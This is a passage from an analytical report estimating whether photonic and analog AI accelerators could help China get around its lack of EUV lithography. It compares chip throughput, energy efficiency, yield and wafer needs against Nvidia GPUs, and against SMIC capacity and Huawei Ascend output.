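Envise also uses its transistors inefficiently. Nvidia's V100, a 12 nm GPU from 2017, performs 125 trillion 16-bit operations a second with 21 billion transistors, so it's nearly twice as fast as Envise with less than half the transistors. But Envise uses about half as much energy per operation. That would be a real advantage where electricity is scarce and 12 nm wafers are plentiful, but China's situation is closer to the reverse.

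Together, 79 of Mythic's M1 chips would use less than half as much power as one H100, but they can store only about 6 billion weights, less than a tenth of a 70-billion-weight model.

### Matching a 2026 accelerator

Epoch AI expects Nvidia's 2026 output to be mostly B300s and the newer Rubin chips. The B300 performs about 2,250 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, 4,500 trillion with 8-bit and 13,500 trillion with 4-bit. It draws about 1.1 kW.

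| Chip and the B300 speed it has to match | Chips per B300 | Power per B300 | Chips for 100,000 B300s | Wafers for 100,000 B300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Envise, 16-bit | 34 | 2.7 kW | 3.4 million | 68,000 optical |
| Envise, 8-bit | 69 | 5.5 kW | 6.9 million | 136,000 optical |
| Envise, 4-bit | 206 | 16 kW | 21 million | 408,000 optical |
| Mythic M1, 8-bit | 180 | 0.5–0.7 kW | 18 million | Up to 75,000 |
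| Google TPU, 8-bit | 49 | 3.7 kW | 4.9 million | Up to 23,000 |

The number format changes the estimate more than any other assumption tested here. A B300 runs six times as fast with 4-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, while Envise has only one published speed. If a model works well at 4 bits, matching a B300 therefore takes six times as many Envise processors as it would at 16 bits.

Lightmatter sees the move to 4-bit numbers as an opportunity, because the energy used by photonic computing rises at least exponentially with precision. A photonic chip designed for 4 bits could therefore save a lot of energy, but it would have to be a different chip from Envise.

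Yield matters less: if only 40% of the optical dies worked, production would need 2.5 times as many wafers. Lower utilization matters only if the alternative loses more of its rated speed than the GPU does. Huawei's Ascend 910C gives a rough idea of how large that extra loss can be. Its rated 16-bit speed is 79% of the H100's, but DeepSeek researchers found that it performs 60% as well, according to CFR, an American think tank.

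### What would make photonics competitive

A photonic processor would need about 1.4 TOPS per watt at 16 bits to match the H100's energy efficiency, which is 1.7 times what Envise achieves. To match the B300 at 4 bits, it would need about 12 TOPS per watt, or 15 times what Envise achieves.

At the present clock rate, four of Lightmatter's proposed 512 × 512 cores would reach

4 × 512 × 512 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 1,050 TOPS,

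slightly more than an H100. How much power they would draw is the crucial unknown. If power grew with the number of inputs and outputs, it would quadruple to about 320 W, which would make the processor a serious competitor to the H100. If it grew with the number of multipliers, it would rise 16-fold to about 1.3 kW, and the energy efficiency would be no better than today.

Even the 320 W version would use more energy per operation than a B300 running at 4 bits, unless it also ran faster at lower precision. It would still need memory that could supply data fast enough.

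### The chips China makes with DUV

China already makes data-centre AI chips without EUV, so photonic and analog hardware would have to improve on those chips. China's most advanced process is N+3, from its largest foundry, SMIC. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in a Huawei phone chip, the Kirin 9030, and found the process significantly less scaled than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

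*Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) reports that SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than TSMC's N6, a 7 nm-class process that uses EUV. SMIC appears to have doubled its tightest pattern twice to reach this density. The Kirin chip made on N+3 is inefficient: its fastest core draws 4.5 W, while Apple's low-power core is 20% faster on 1 W, though some of the difference comes from the chip's design.

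Yield is a bigger problem for AI chips than for phone chips, because AI chips are larger. If defects fall randomly on the wafer, the share of good dies is

Y = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per unit area and A is the die's area. Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² phone chip with a 70% yield. At the same defect density, an 800 mm² die would have a yield of only 12%.

For this reason, TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) judged in March that N+3 would not be viable for data-centre AI chips. Two months later, TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) described a workaround, which is to make smaller dies and join them in one package. Huawei is doing this, having gone from two dies of about 665 mm² in the 910C to two of about 400 mm² in the Ascend 950. In Epoch AI's example, that change would raise the yield from about 18% to 35%.

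Estimates of how many chips China can make differ a good deal. In *The Lithography Loophole*, an American Enterprise Institute report, Fedasiuk and Torres (2026) estimate that Chinese companies bought about 90 immersion DUV machines in 2024 alone, enough for several million 7 nm-class wafers. They think China can almost certainly meet Huawei's target of 1.6 million logic dies in 2026.

The wafer estimate is a theoretical maximum, because a factory also needs etching tools, clean rooms and trained staff, and many of those machines make older chips. SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026, or 720,000 a year.

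The die target looks realistic, though. Fedasiuk and Torres cite yields as low as 20% for SMIC's 5 nm process and costs 40% to 50% above TSMC's. Even at a 20% yield, 1.6 million 400 mm² dies would take about 45,000 wafers, less than a month of SMIC's estimated capacity.

Huawei can't have all of that capacity. *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes manufacturing capacity as a more immediate constraint on China's AI chips than design skill. *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (James, 2026) reports that SMIC's factories were already running at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that an Ascend processor takes about eight months from bare wafer to packaged chip, compared with three months for similar processes at TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner report that SMIC is now licensing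 its N+2 and N+3 processes to the foundry group Hua Hong at the government's direction, which should eventually add capacity.

With HBM as the main bottleneck, Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, up from 800,000 in 2025.

| Chip | Likely memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Ordinary DRAM, probably similar to LPDDR | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | HBM stockpiled before the 2024 controls or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
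| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

Together these chips have the rated computing power of 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce. Epoch AI acknowledges that the smuggling figure is highly speculative. The figure for Chinese HBM may also be too high, since Downing reported in late November that no Chinese maker had HBM in volume yet.

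Huawei admits that supply can't keep up, according to *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026). *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), citing an article in The Information, reports that Huawei has asked some customers to find their own HBM for a coming chip. Smugglers reportedly attach HBM to processors too weak for any data centre, because US rules classify such a package by its processor, and workshops in China then remove the memory. A Shenzhen broker put the price of one HBM3E unit at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. The account relies heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no volumes.

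The 950PR is the most important chip in the table for the bypass argument because it apparently needs neither EUV nor HBM. Each chip performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, the same as 15 Envise processors, so Huawei's planned 750,000 would equal about 11 million Envise processors. The 950PR's slower memory limits it mainly to processing prompts. Manufacturing it also depends on DUV machines, most of which are imported.

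Even this route leaves China far behind. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese HBM alone, Huawei's output in 2028 would equal about a million H100s, or 1% of Nvidia's. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, it would reach 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030. Fedasiuk and Torres expect China to close the gap in logic chips faster than many policymakers anticipate. Both could be right, because China could make plenty of logic dies and still lack the HBM for them.

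### What analysts and researchers expect from photonics

MERICS is fairly optimistic about photonic chips. Its analyst Antonia Hmaidi thinks they suit China's search for technologies in which it can leapfrog its rivals, because they could be useful for both AI and quantum computing. The wafer estimates above support MERICS's view that manufacturing capacity isn't the problem. But at Envise's density, a year's output from a line the size of the one in Wuxi would match only about 10,000 H100s, even if every die worked.

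Some Chinese commentators have made much larger claims. In 2023 Chen Wenling, an economist at a government-backed think tank, said photonic chips would be over 1,000 times faster than current silicon chips, according to CSIS. Envise, a photonic processor that came out in 2025, has a fifteenth of the H100's speed. CSIS makes the much more defensible claim that photonic processors with older electronics could conceivably match the best electronic systems on certain AI tasks.

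China is expanding its research on optical computing. In June 2026 Shanghai Jiao Tong University opened the Shanghai Key Laboratory of Integrated Photonic Computing Chips and Systems, which will work on chip designs, optical components, algorithms and commercial uses. Its director, Zou Weiwen, calls optical computing an important route to more computing power, but says researchers must overcome fundamental scientific challenges before the chips reach their theoretical performance (Jiang, 2026, *Facing US chip curbs, China launches photonics lab*). His caution is more credible than his praise because he has an interest in promoting the field.

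### Training, inference and sensing

A bypass is least likely for training. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators is mostly useful for training very large models, and replacing it with 1.5 million slower processors would greatly increase the number of chips that have to exchange results. Software is also a problem. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips and went back to Nvidia, even though Huawei had sent engineers to help. The Ascend is an ordinary digital accelerator, so training on a photonic machine would probably be even harder.

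Inference, or running a finished model, is less demanding. A large service could load the same model onto thousands of groups of analog chips and leave the weights in place. The 7.9 million M1 chips that match 100,000 H100s could hold about 9,000 copies of a 70-billion-weight model. This would make sense only if demand for the model kept all the copies busy and the chips stayed accurate on a model that large.

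**Sensing** could be the first use in which AI hardware bypasses leading-edge fabs. Tsinghua University's ACCEL chip processes images as light, without first converting every pixel to a digital number. SMIC made it in a 180 nm process. CSIS cites claims that it is 3,000 times faster than a top GPU on certain narrow vision tasks and 4 million times more energy-efficient, but these results are weak evidence of how it would perform on language models. Shanghai Jiao Tong University's LightGen, an all-optical chip from December 2025, handles a wider range of tasks and reportedly generates images and video faster and more efficiently than an A100.

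Cameras, drones and robots also need much less computing power than a data centre, so one chip like the M1 can be enough. But China can already make digital chips for such devices at 28 nm or 7 nm. Better analog and optical versions would save power and might allow faster reactions, without adding much to the computing power China is short of.
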